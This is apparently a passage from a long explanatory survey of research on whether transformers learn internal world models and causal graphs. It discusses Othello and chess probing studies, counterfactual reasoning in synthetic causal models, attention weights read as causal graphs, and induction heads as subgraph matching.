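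Their results also bear on the first arrow, from moves to board. They found a direction in the model's vectors for discs that the latest move had just flipped. When they subtracted it for one such disc, the errors for the board without that flip fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The model therefore represents an effect of the latest move as well as the resulting position. But it can't work out the position in the order in which it came about. In the game, each board results from the previous board and one more move, for up to 60 moves. An eight-layer transformer has no room for 60 successive updates, so it must combine information from many moves at once. (Some attention heads attend only to one player's moves, and researchers have tried to extract whole causal graphs from attention in Othello and chess models.)

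The board representation doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour either. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then and more of them are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough, such as checking what surrounds an empty square. Yet edits to the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for the same task, or that it makes a quick prediction in early layers and uses the board to refine it in later ones. On either account, the network contains both a world model and a shortcut, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

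Probes can decode the board from a smaller model even when the model does not use it to choose moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained Othello models with one, four and eight layers. Probes on the first layer were about equally accurate in all three. But editing the board representation in the one-layer model did not change its moves in the expected way, while a four-layer model with a single attention head responded much like the original model.

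*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested whether the result held across architectures by training seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 random games, their error rates ranged from 34% to 77%. Models already trained on ordinary text often did worse than those that started from random parameters.

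Yuan and Søgaard also had the models produce two moves in a row, and the error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If each move had failed independently at the one-move rate, the two-move rate would have been below 0.2%. They also showed that a linear map could closely align the internal vectors of different models. They see this as stronger evidence for a world model than probes provide. But all the models were trained on the same games, so they could also agree because they had learned the same surface statistics. Editing the board tests that possibility directly.

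### Separating the model from the probe

In a world with known rules, a researcher can also ask what the strings would have looked like under different rules. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses this to solve the problem that a probe may compute the structure itself instead of reading it from the model's representations.

Jin and Rinard's world is an 8 × 8 grid with a robot that obeys five commands: move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. They describe this world as a structural causal model (SCM) in which each new state has two direct causes, the previous state and the latest command. Each training string gives the first state of the grid, the last state, and a program of six to ten commands that leads from one to the other, but not the states in between. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on a million of these strings, and it wrote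 a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

The question was whether the model's vectors encode the hidden states, in particular where the robot is, which way it faces and whether there is a rock in front of it. But the vectors also contain the commands, so a powerful probe could learn the rules from its training labels and work out the states by running the program itself.

Jin and Rinard therefore trained the probe a second time, on labels from a world with altered rules. In that world "turn right" makes the robot turn left, "turn left" makes it move, and "move" makes it turn right. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". Under the true rules, it ends up one square to the east, facing east. Under the altered rules, it turns left and then right, so it stays on its square and faces north again. The two worlds are equally complicated, so a probe that computed the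 robot's state by itself would be equally accurate in both. If the probe is more accurate in the true world, the difference must come from what the model learned.

In symbols, let acc(A, B) be the accuracy when the model has trained in world A and the probe has trained and been scored in world B. The model's contribution is

acc(true, true) − acc(altered, true)

but measuring the second term means training a whole new language model. Jin and Rinard prove that acc(true, altered) can take its place, provided the altered world is no harder for the probe, both when the model has trained in the same world as the probe and when it has trained in the other. The result is then a lower bound on the model's contribution. To avoid giving away the answer, they also removed the last state from the strings they used for probing.

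They divided the hidden states into two groups. States that follow six to ten commands sometimes appear in the training strings as last states, so the data show what the commands must have done by then. States after fewer or more commands never appear. The results, in approximate percentages, were:

| States | Probe | Accuracy | Credited to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 commands | One hidden layer | 48 | 12 |
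| After 6 to 10 commands | Two hidden layers | 51 | 15 |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 commands | One hidden layer | 52 | 4 |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 commands | Two hidden layers | 58 | 7 |

The probes were more accurate on the second group, but most of that accuracy came from the probes themselves rather than the model. The model's contribution was positive in every case, including when a probe was trained on one group and tested on the other.

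The apparent size of the contribution depends on how the rules are altered. When Jin and Rinard swapped only "turn right" and "turn left", it fell to about zero. They explain that this swap usually just mirrors the robot's path, so the labels in the two worlds are too similar to tell apart. They also argue that a positive result in one suitable altered world is enough to show that the model learned something. That follows from their proof, but how much the model learned remains uncertain. Unlike the Othello studies, the experiment didn't edit the hidden states, so it doesn't show that the model uses them to write its programs.

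### Counterfactual answers from interventional data

Neither a board nor a grid requires a model to distinguish seeing from doing. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, built a set of worlds that do. Each is an SCM with four variables, V₁ to V₄, and this equation for each of them:

Vⱼ = constant + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ + Uⱼ, summed over the variables that come before Vⱼ

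Every constant and weight is −1, 0 or 1, and a weight of 0 means there is no arrow. Uⱼ is small random noise drawn from a bell curve. There are four constants and six possible arrows, which makes 3¹⁰ or 59,049 different SCMs. Each SCM has an arbitrary four-letter name.

The training text, in a simple invented language, had two kinds of string. Each data string named a structural causal model (SCM), listed which variables were set and to what values, and gave one noisy result. Each inference string named an SCM and gave an observation, a counterfactual question, and the correct answer. For 1,000 of the SCMs, the text contained only data strings.

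Answering a counterfactual question requires knowing which variables cause which and also inferring the noise in the observed case. Suppose V₂ equals V₁ plus noise that averages zero, and we observe that V₁ is 0.5 and V₂ is 0.8. The noise must have been 0.3, so if V₁ had been 2, V₂ would have been 2.3. If somebody sets V₁ to 2 in a new case, the best prediction for V₂ is 2.0, because we don't know the noise in that case.

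On the 1,000 SCMs without inference strings, the trained transformer's predicted averages were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that gave the same answer to every question. The model did just as well on these SCMs as on the others, where its error was 0.017. The text never contained the answers for these SCMs, so the model must have learned the facts about each one from the data strings, learned how to answer counterfactual questions from inference strings about other SCMs, and combined the two.

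This is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained on prediction can learn only associations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte make the same point as Lampinen and colleagues, that a passive learner's data can include the results of interventions. The result also doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem. Interventional data usually don't settle counterfactual questions, as in the broken glass example, but here all the SCMs have the same form, with additive noise, and the inference strings contained plenty of evidence of that form.

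The training text also made the task easier. A special token marks every intervention, while ordinary writers often leave it unclear whether somebody caused an event or only observed it. Training also included about 3,000 data strings for each SCM. And because arrows can only run from a lower-numbered variable to a higher-numbered one, the model had to learn only whether each arrow existed and whether its effect was positive or negative, not which way it pointed. The study is therefore strong evidence that a model can learn to use causal structure, but not that it can discover which of two things is the cause.

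Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the SCM inside the network by training linear probes to read each constant and weight from the vector at the end of the SCM's name. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The probes read the constant for V₁ almost perfectly. For the other nine numbers, the best accuracy in any layer ranged from 50% to 77%, far too low to account for the model's nearly perfect answers. The vector may hold the rest of the information in a non-linear form, or the model may retrieve it only once it reaches the question.

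They then edited the vectors so that the probe decoded an arrow from V₁ to V₂ where there had been none. The model's answers changed to the correct ones for the SCM with the extra arrow. Of these studies, this comes closest to editing a causal graph inside a network, because it changes an arrow and not just the value of a variable. But they report the result for only one question, and they made the edit in an early layer, where the probe for that arrow was right less than half the time. A test over thousands of questions, like the one for Othello, would be much more convincing.

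### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A model can predict well without a consistent record of the state of its world. The reason is that different histories can lead to the same state. In Othello, these two openings produce the same board:

- C5, E6, F3, E3, F4
- C5, E6, F4, E3, F3

Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board position, with the same legal moves. A player can see this by looking at the board, but a model that receives only the moves has to learn that the two sequences are equivalent. If it doesn't, its next-token accuracy, the usual test, falls very little.

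A model can predict possible turns with high accuracy without learning a consistent street map. In a grid of streets, going one block east and then one block north leads to the same corner as going north and then east. Suppose a river blocks the way north from that corner, and 99% of the routes in the training data that reach it go east first. A model that tracks the route instead of the corner could learn that north is impossible after those routes, but still predict "north" after the other 1%. On new routes with the same mix, its predictions at that corner would be right 99% of the time. But a map drawn from its predictions would need a street across the river that only drivers who went north first could use.

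The opposite mistake, treating different states as the same, can be even harder to notice. Suppose a model is trained on the movements of a lift that goes up or down one floor at a time in a 100-storey building. If the model always predicts that the lift may go either way, its predictions are almost always legal, failing only at the top and bottom floors, even though it has no representation of where the lift is.

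Vafa and colleagues tested for such mistakes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), the study behind the MIT article on driving directions in New York. They built three sets of routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan: shortest paths, noisy shortest paths, and random walks. They then trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on each set. The best model for shortest paths had 89.3 million parameters, and the best models for the other two sets had 1.5 billion each. The models could plan routes, but the street maps that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the models' predictions bore little resemblance to Manhattan.

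A street map is a directed graph, so this is a failure of graph matching in the strict sense. The models had learned which turns tend to follow which, and enough about destinations to reach them, but their predictions did not come from a single graph of the actual streets. This result doesn't contradict the Othello experiments, which tested whether the model's representation of the board affects its moves. A model could use a representation that is right in most games and still treat some move sequences differently even though they lead to the same position.

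### An opponent that looks for mistakes

If a model's errors occur mainly after unusual sequences of moves, random tests will rarely find them. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) therefore search for these errors. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every valid sequence of moves, so one counterexample proves that a model isn't sound.

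They trained 24 chess models of 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods. In each test game, an adversary plays White and the model plays Black, starting after ten moves from a training game. The adversary must play legally, and it wins if the model plays an illegal move. The strongest version of the adversary checks every legal move and picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

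On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data played legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. None of the 24 was sound. For a model trained in the standard way on 10 million random games, the results depended heavily on who played White:

| White's moves | Games in which the model made an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The model's own choices, with illegal ones corrected | 17% |
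| Random legal moves | 67% |
| The strongest adversary | 97% |

The adversary must be steering the model into positions where it has learned the rules poorly, because a constant error rate wouldn't explain the last figure. A model that made an illegal move once in 400 turns, regardless of the position, would get through 70 turns without one in about 84% of games.

Models trained on large collections of games between people or chess engines seemed more robust. The strongest adversary beat the standard model trained on 16 million human games only about 38% of the time. But it beat the model 86% of the time when each game began with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity think the model had seemed robust because its moves kept leading the game back towards familiar positions. Games between good players also don't show the difference between an illegal move and a bad one, since good players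 avoid both.

Many models became extremely unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the maximum in their training data, especially models trained with a method that rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves. This failure resembles the problem of equivalent histories. The legal moves in a chess position don't depend on how many moves the players have already made, so a model that relied only on the position would not fail in this way.

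Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the models use the boards that probes find in them. An adversary that tried to make the probe's board as wrong as possible was often bad at getting the model to play illegal moves, sometimes worse than letting the model play against itself. When it did succeed against a model with a large training set, the model's illegal move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. Training a model to output the board alongside its moves made almost no difference to soundness.

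This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Othello edits, because the two methods examine different stages of the computation. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, after which the model only converts its vector into token scores. By then, the model may already have used its representation of the board in the middle layers, where the Othello edits were made. Balogh and Jelasity also didn't edit that representation to see whether the model's moves changed. Their results show that a readable board in the last layer doesn't guarantee legal play, but they are weaker evidence that the board has no effect anywhere in the network. Balogh and Jelasity also cite an analysis by jylin04 and colleagues that found Othello-GPT's world model to be fragmented, which would fit a network that computes the board correctly using many partial rules.

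### Single mechanisms and whole graphs

A causal model is useful largely because its parts can be combined in new ways. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) tests whether language models can combine such parts, using an invented world whose causal graph has no loops and whose variables are each either true or false. The researchers trained the models on text describing events in this world. Like some of the models that Yuan and Søgaard tested, these had already learned from ordinary text, so the experiment controls what they learned about the invented world but not what they knew beforehand. The test questions covered simple prediction, association and intervention.

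The models learned individual mechanisms. They also handled changes in how often things happened, as long as the training text included some examples from the changed conditions. But they had difficulty with new combinations of mechanisms, new kinds of scenario, and applying what they had learned for one task to a related one. The study concludes that they had learned local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole.

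In the chain of ten variables from the last section, a model of this kind could be right about all nine links and still be unreliable on the other 36 answers. Questions about interventions often require connecting links, because the effect people care about may be several steps from what they change.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer combined mechanisms correctly in structural causal models (SCMs) for which it had seen no worked answers. But each of those SCMs had the same four variables, in the same order and with the same kind of equation, as 58,049 others whose worked answers it had seen. Butkus and Kriegeskorte did not test the transformer on an SCM with a fifth variable.

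## Attention weights read as a causal graph

Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information from one token to another. For each input, every attention head computes a table of weights, in which row i shows how much token i draws from itself and from each earlier token. A researcher can treat the tokens as nodes and the weights as arrows, and so get a graph without training a probe or deciding in advance what to look for.

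It is hard to work out what an arrow in a graph of attention weights means. Buehler (2025), in *Graph-Aware Isomorphic Attention for Adaptive Dynamics in Transformers*, calls this graph a "causal graph", but only in the sense that a token can draw on earlier tokens, not later ones. GPT-style models enforce this rule by masking later tokens, even before training, so a graph that is causal in this sense is no evidence that a model has learned about causes. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, make a stronger claim. They treat the weights as total influences in a structural causal model (SCM) and try to work back to the direct causes.

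### Total influence and direct arrows

In a linear SCM, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise:

X = GX + U, and therefore X = (I − G)⁻¹U

X lists the variables and U lists their noise terms. G is a matrix of arrow weights, with the weight of the arrow from j to i in row i and column j, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix (I − G)⁻¹ equals I + G + G² + …, and each entry is the total influence of one variable on another, found by multiplying the weights along each path of arrows from the first to the second and adding the results. If a unit of rain adds 2 units of wetness and a unit of wetness adds 3 units of slipperiness, a unit of rain adds 6 units of slipperiness, even though no arrow runs directly from Rain to Slippery.

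An attention head computes something similar:

Z = AV

V holds a value vector for each token, the information that other tokens can copy from it. A holds the attention weights, and Z is the head's output. In both equations, a table of influences turns inputs into outputs, and earlier items can influence later ones but not the reverse. However, (I − G)⁻¹ has ones on its diagonal, while each row of A adds up to 1, so Rohekar and colleagues divide each row of A by its diagonal entry and equate the result with (I − G)⁻¹. The value vectors then correspond to the noise, and the outputs to the variables.

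Three tokens are enough to show how this works:

| | Attention to tokens 1, 2 and 3 | After dividing by the diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |

Tokens 1 and 2 can each reach the next token only directly, so the arrow 1 → 2 has a weight of 1 and the arrow 2 → 3 has a weight of 0.5. The total influence of token 1 on token 3 is also 0.5, but the path through token 2 accounts for all of it (1 × 0.5 = 0.5), so there is no direct arrow from token 1 to token 3. The graph is therefore 1 → 2 → 3, even though token 3 puts a quarter of its attention on token 1. If token 3's attention had been 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the total influence of token 1 would have been 0.6, with 0.4 through token 2 and a direct arrow with a weight of 0.2.

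Any masked attention table yields some G in this way, even one from an untrained model. Newman's objection therefore applies, and the graph matters only if it predicts something about the model's behaviour.

### Independence tests and a confidence score

In a real attention table, the subtraction almost never leaves exactly zero, and a hidden common cause can make two tokens look directly connected. Rohekar and colleagues therefore look for conditional independence, as in the street example. From the last layer's attention table, they calculate the correlations that the tokens' variables would have if their noise terms were independent and had equal variance. In the three-token case, the correlation is 0.71 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.58 between tokens 2 and 3, and 0.41 between tokens 1 and 3. Since 0.71 × 0.58 is 0.41, the chain accounts for the whole correlation between tokens 1 and 3, and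 their partial correlation, the correlation that remains once token 2 is known, is 0.

The procedure adds one token at a time and connects it to every earlier token. It then removes the edge between two tokens if it finds that they are independent given some set of other tokens. The finished graph may leave some arrowheads undecided, because a hidden common cause could explain some of the connections equally well.

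Each test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a partial correlation at least that strong if the two tokens were really independent. The procedure treats a pair as dependent if the p-value is below 0.01. The confidence score for an attention table is

R = H(p-values of 0.01 or more) − H(p-values below 0.01)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the values are. P-values from independent pairs should spread evenly, while those from dependent pairs should pile up near zero, so a high score means that the tests separate the pairs cleanly. It doesn't mean that the graph is correct. The p-values are also hard to take literally, because a p-value depends on the size of a sample and a single attention table has no obvious sample size.

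### Clear graphs and legal moves

Rohekar and colleagues tested the method on two models that other researchers had trained on games people played to win. One was the version of Othello-GPT trained on about 132,000 such games, and the other was a chess model trained on about 2.9 million. For each game, they used a test set of 1,000 sequences of random legal moves, except for the shorter chess sequences, where errors were rare and they used 10,000. Random play differs a lot from human play, so memorised sequences help a model less.

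In one Othello game, Black's first move (move 1) turned a disc black. White's reply (move 2) trapped a disc that had been black from the start, so it didn't depend on move 1. Black's next move (move 3) was legal only because of the disc that move 1 had flipped, and White's next move (move 4) depended on moves 1 and 2. So the arrows should be 1 → 3, 1 → 4 and 2 → 4, and the method recovered all three. In a chess example, some arrows run from a move to a later one it made possible and others from a move to a reply it provoked, so the arrows don't all mean the same thing. The paper gives only individual examples, with no measure of how often the recovered arrows match the rules.

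Its main result is about the confidence score. In both games, the models were more likely to produce a legal move when the score was higher. For Othello, the researchers also compared the average score before legal moves with the average before illegal ones, at six sequence lengths from 15 to 30 moves. They repeated the comparison with different sets of tests:

| Independence tests used | Lengths with a significant difference |
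|---|---|
| Pairs of tokens alone, which the paper equates with raw attention | 20 |
| Pairs with exactly one other token known | 17 |
| Both of the above | 17 and 20 |
| All the tests needed to build the graph | 15 to 22 |

Raw attention was almost uninformative, succeeding in only one of six comparisons. Six independent comparisons at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time, so that success could easily be chance. The full set of tests did better, and the difference had the expected sign at every game length. But the results at each length came from the same 1,000 games, cut to different lengths, so they aren't separate confirmations.

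The correlation between clear graphs and legal moves may have a common cause. Some random games look more like human play than others. On those games, a model's attention might yield clearer graphs and its moves might more often be legal, whether or not it uses anything like a causal graph.

In a second experiment, the researchers switched off attention heads and measured how often the model's next move was legal. They had 8,000 confidence scores, one for each of the eight last-layer heads in each of 1,000 games. They switched off the lowest-scoring 10% of heads, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, then repeated this starting with the highest-scoring heads. Accuracy fell less when they removed the low-scoring heads, so the heads with clearer graphs contribute more to legal play.

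This is better evidence than the correlation, but switching off a head removes everything it does. A high-scoring head may matter because it copies useful information about the board, even if the arrows derived from its weights play no part. A more precise test would change the attention behind a single arrow and check whether the next move changes as the rules require. The Othello studies ran a similar test by editing single discs.

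### What the derivation assumes

Calculating the correlations depends on the assumption that the noise terms, here the value vectors, are independent across tokens. Rohekar and colleagues justify this with the central limit theorem. The theorem implies that a sum of many independent parts tends towards a bell curve, but not that one token's value vector is independent of another's. Some dependence is likely, because by the last layer, earlier attention layers have mixed information from many tokens into each vector. If the noise terms of tokens 1 and 3 had a correlation of 0.5 in the example above, the true partial correlation between those tokens would be 0.38. The method would still give 0, because it uses only the attention weights.

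The method takes its graph from only the last layer, because that is the last place where one token can affect another. It treats everything before that as preparation of the noise terms. But the edits that changed Othello-GPT's moves acted on its middle layers, so much of the computation that depends on the rules may happen before the last layer.

Another limit is that attention weights are never negative, so no token can have a negative total influence on another. But many real causes reduce their effects, as when an awning keeps the pavement below it drier.

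The method also produces a separate graph for every sequence and every head. A model with eight heads in its last layer produces eight graphs for one game, and Rohekar and colleagues average the graphs' scores without merging them into one graph. By contrast, the street has one causal graph, whichever story someone tells about it. Rohekar and colleagues accept that attention captures only associations, the lowest of Pearl's three levels, and that inferring causes from them requires further assumptions.

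### Attention as an explanation

Researchers had already disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which show how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. They also found very different sets of weights that gave the same prediction. If a model gives the same answer when its attention moves from "tile" to "carpet", the original weight on "tile" is a poor explanation of that answer.

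Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must account for the whole model. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with a model whose attention weights are all equal and a check of how much the weights vary between training runs. Even when they found alternative weights that gave the same predictions, those weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test, so the original weights carried some information that the alternatives lacked. They tested recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, so their results don't settle the question for transformers.

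In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) tested whether a transformer's forecasts reveal which variables cause which, using simulated time series with known causal graphs. Suppose rain on Monday wets the ground on Tuesday, and the wet ground makes a path slippery on Wednesday. An ideal forecast of how slippery the path will be, if it already takes Tuesday's ground into account, won't change when we alter Monday's rain. They prove that, under certain assumptions, one variable directly causes another exactly when changing the first, with the other variables held fixed, changes the ideal forecast of the second. They estimated this sensitivity with a method related to gradients and recovered the graphs well, often better than specialised algorithms did.

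Attention was a much worse guide to the same graphs. In one-layer transformers, graphs taken from attention were fairly accurate, but in deep ones the weights reflected little of the structure the model had learned. Each layer mixes information from different tokens, so a weight in a late layer no longer corresponds to a single input. This is consistent with the weak results for raw attention in Othello. The gradient method, however, assumes that causes act with a delay and that hidden variables create no misleading dependencies. When Wang and colleagues added hidden variables, the transformers learned false causal links. The problem would probably be worse for text, because it leaves out so many relevant variables.

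### How training can put a graph into attention

Other work starts from a known graph and studies whether training encodes it in the attention weights. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) fixed a graph over the positions in a sequence, where each position has at most one parent, which always comes earlier. Each sequence has its own random table of probabilities for each token given its parent token. The last token is random, and the model must predict what would follow from it. The graph is the same for every sequence, so the model can store it in its parameters, but it must estimate the probabilities separately for each one.

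For example, take the arrows 1 → 2, 1 → 3, 2 → 4 and 3 → 5 and the sequence a, b, b, c, a, b. To predict what follows the final b, the model should look at the positions whose parent is b, which are positions 4 and 5. These hold c and a, so it should predict c or a with a probability of one half each. A model that wrongly assumed that every token depends on the one before it would predict b or c.

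A transformer with two attention layers can do this. In the first layer, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's token. In the second layer, the final position attends to every position whose copied token matches its own token, and averages the tokens at those positions. When each token's parent is the token just before it, this mechanism is an induction head.

Nichani and colleagues prove that training leads to this solution. Attention starts out evenly spread, and training increases the weights on the tokens that carry the most information about the current one. The parent always carries the most, because anything that other earlier tokens reveal comes through the parent. Suppose tokens are 0 or 1 and match their parents 80% of the time, and therefore their grandparents 68%. The formula in the proof gives the parent a score of 0.36 and the grandparent 0.22. Attention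 to the parent grows fastest, and in long sequences it ends up close to 100%.

The proof covers a heavily simplified transformer with no feed-forward parts, most of its parameters fixed at zero, and its two layers trained one after the other. For graphs with several parents per position, there is no proof that training finds the solution, but in experiments each head learned to attend to a different parent. The setup determines the direction of the arrows by guaranteeing that causes come first. The scores could not show which of two tokens is the cause, because each carries the same amount of information about the other.

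Ordinary writing also doesn't follow a fixed graph over positions, since the fifth word doesn't always depend on the third. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) lets the graph vary between sequences. Each token depends on the one a certain number of steps back, and the model has to infer that number from each sequence, which amounts to choosing among several possible causal graphs.

In the network that Nichani and colleagues describe, the first layer's attention weights represent direct arrows, whereas Rohekar and colleagues treat the last layer's attention as total influence. Treating direct arrows as total influence can produce absurd results. Suppose the true graph is 1 → 2 → 3, and in a layer of direct arrows, token 2 attends to tokens 1 and 2 with weights 0.98 and 0.02, while token 3 attends to tokens 1, 2 and 3 with weights 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Dividing each token's weights by its weight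 on itself and then subtracting the indirect path would give an arrow from token 1 to token 3 with a weight of about −4,800, where there should be none. This doesn't refute the reading of the last layer, but researchers have to establish what the weights represent in each layer before turning them into a graph.

*Models with a Cause* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2026) studies the predictions of transformers instead of their attention. It proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from sequences of tokens if the tokens are in temporal order and meet standard causal assumptions. The order distinguishes A → B → C from its reverse. The paper's experiments used synthetic sequences to test whether transformers learn the statistical properties that such algorithms need.

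The synthetic data came from mixtures of Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before. In such data, two sequences with the same first token and the same number of each kind of step are equally probable. AABAB and ABAAB, for example, both start with A and contain one step from A to A, two from A to B and one from B to A. The transformers learned this property and the right conditional independencies in the sense that they ranked the possibilities correctly, though they didn't match the exact probabilities. A ranking may be enough to show that one token affects another, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe the results as initial evidence about "token-level causal structures".

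### Tokens and events

In Othello and chess, each token stands for a move, and the tokens appear in the order in which the players made the moves. A graph among the tokens is therefore also a graph among events. Ordinary text is different, as two sentences about the street show:

- It rained, so the pavement got wet and became slippery.
- The pavement was slippery because it was wet, and it was wet because it had rained.

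Both sentences describe the event graph Rain → Wet → Slippery. But in a GPT-style model, arrows can run only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in the second sentence a chain through the same three words would have to run from "slippery" to "wet" to "rained".

Such a chain could still correctly describe how the sentence was produced, since a word for an effect can influence a later word for its cause, as "puddles" did with "rained" in an earlier example. An arrow between tokens describes the effect of changing a word, not the effect of changing the event it refers to.

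The nodes of the two graphs don't correspond one to one either. "Because" has a token but is not an event, "wet" appears twice in the second sentence for a single event, and an unmentioned sprinkler has no token. Testing whether the graphs are isomorphic therefore requires first deciding which tokens stand for which events. Later text can also change the event graph a reader has in mind, for instance by revealing that a neighbour had hosed the pavement, but masking prevents it from changing the attention weights among earlier tokens.

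*Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method for BERT, a model that can attend in both directions. It assumes that an SCM with the tokens as its variables generated each training sequence. If this holds and the transformer predicts perfectly, the paper's theorem guarantees that the true graph is among those the procedure cannot rule out. The paper adds that a graph with no causal meaning can still show which tokens are conditionally independent. For ordinary text, it is safer to interpret the graph as showing only conditional independence.

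The order of tokens can differ from the order of causes, which also affects what a model can learn. *CausalNTP* (2026) studies training samples that list variables either in causal order or in some other order. It reports that ordinary next-token training on either order doesn't produce a model that predicts from causes if the order changes when the model is in use. Its remedy is to train the model to make the same predictions from samples in either order. In theory, if training also finds the smallest network that can do this, the model will predict each variable only from its direct causes. The remedy requires samples whose causal order is known, and ordinary text doesn't specify that order.

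## Subgraph matching as an explanation of how concepts are represented

A graph drawn from attention weights connects the tokens of one particular text, but a concept has to apply across many texts. Take the concept of a side effect. A drug lowers a patient's blood pressure and also gives her a cough. A new road shortens people's journeys and also floods a field. The two cases have no nouns in common, but both contain this pattern:

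Wanted effect ← Action → Unwanted effect

The matching hypothesis claims that concepts in general are patterns of relations, which we can draw as small labelled graphs, and that a language model recognises a concept by finding its pattern inside a larger graph the model has built from the context. The first claim resembles conceptual role semantics, a philosophical theory on which a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts. The second means that models compute something like subgraph matching. The hypothesis predicts that a model should still recognise a concept when the nouns change and the relations stay the same, but not when the relations between the same nouns are rearranged.

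### Matching one labelled edge

The smallest case is a pattern with a single edge. Suppose a novel introduces a character as "Mrs Okafor", and the word "Mrs" appears again many pages later. Two attention heads are enough to predict "Okafor", as in the two-layer network that Nichani and colleagues describe. A previous-token head copies "Mrs" into the vector at "Okafor", and an induction head in a later layer uses that copy to find "Okafor" and raise its probability.

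*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of these heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) calls the operation "match-and-copy" and notes that in large models, induction heads emerge at about the same time as a marked change in the training loss.

In graph terms, every pair of neighbouring tokens is an arrow from the earlier token to the later one. When the current token is "Mrs", the induction head finds an arrow that matches the pattern "Mrs → ?" and returns the token it points to. This takes little computation because the first token has to match exactly, so there are no alternative pairings to try.

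Matching exact labels also makes the mechanism too narrow for most concepts. After a passage about the drug and the cough, an induction head has no matching label to use in a passage about the road and the field. Its arrows mean only "was followed by", so it treats a day followed by a night the same way as a spark followed by a fire, although only the spark causes what follows it.

### Assembling a larger pattern over several layers

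Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sequence to Structure*, trained small transformers to find patterns of three to five nodes in graphs. The nodes that form a pattern can have different names in different graphs. Each input was a string that listed every node with the nodes it points to, along with a token or short description for the wanted pattern, and the model had to output the nodes that form it. The graphs had 4 to 16 nodes, and no test graph was isomorphic to a training graph. Only exact answers counted as correct.

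They explain the networks' success by a process they call Induced Substructure Filtration, in which successive layers find larger and larger parts of the pattern. Take a square made of a chain of three arrows, a → b → c → d, and a fourth arrow from a to d. Suppose the network has to find it in a graph with five nodes and these arrows:

2 → 4, 4 → 3, 3 → 1, 2 → 1, 0 → 4

One possible filtration starts from the end of the chain:

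1. Look for c → d. There are 20 ordered pairs of different nodes, and the five that have an arrow survive.
2. Add b, which must point to c. Three candidates survive: 2 → 4 → 3, 0 → 4 → 3 and 4 → 3 → 1.
3. Add a, which must point to both b and d. Nothing points to 2 or 0, so the first two candidates fail. Both 2 and 0 point to 4, but only 2 also points to 1. The answer is 2, 4, 3, 1.

Dai and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out such a search. In their construction, every candidate starts with a score of 1, and each step updates it:

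new score = old score − newly checked arrows that are missing − 1 if two pattern nodes share a graph node

A complete match keeps a score of 1. The near miss 0, 4, 3, 1 also scores 1 for the first two steps, but its score drops to 0 at the third because there is no arrow from node 0 to node 1.

Despite the process's name, its formal definition of a match is non-induced, meaning it allows extra arrows among the matched nodes. A search using this definition would therefore find the side-effect pattern even when the unwanted effect caused the wanted one, as when a bitter medicine works by making the patient vomit.

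Accuracy depended on the number of layers, the amount of training data and the pattern:

| Training graphs | Layers | Triangles found | Squares found | Pentagons found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 53.0% | 19.4% | 36.3% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 96.6% | 39.9% | 56.4% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 99.5% | 72.5% | 70.6% |
| 300,000 | 4 | 99.5% | 94.0% | 86.3% |
| 400,000 | 4 | 98.0% | 96.2% | 86.1% |
| 400,000 | 5 | 99.8% | 96.8% | 89.2% |

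With 300,000 training graphs, adding a fourth layer didn't change accuracy on triangles but raised it by more than 20 points on squares. Dai and colleagues conclude that patterns with more nodes need more layers. That is roughly right, but the number of nodes isn't the only factor, since networks with little training data found pentagons more often than squares.

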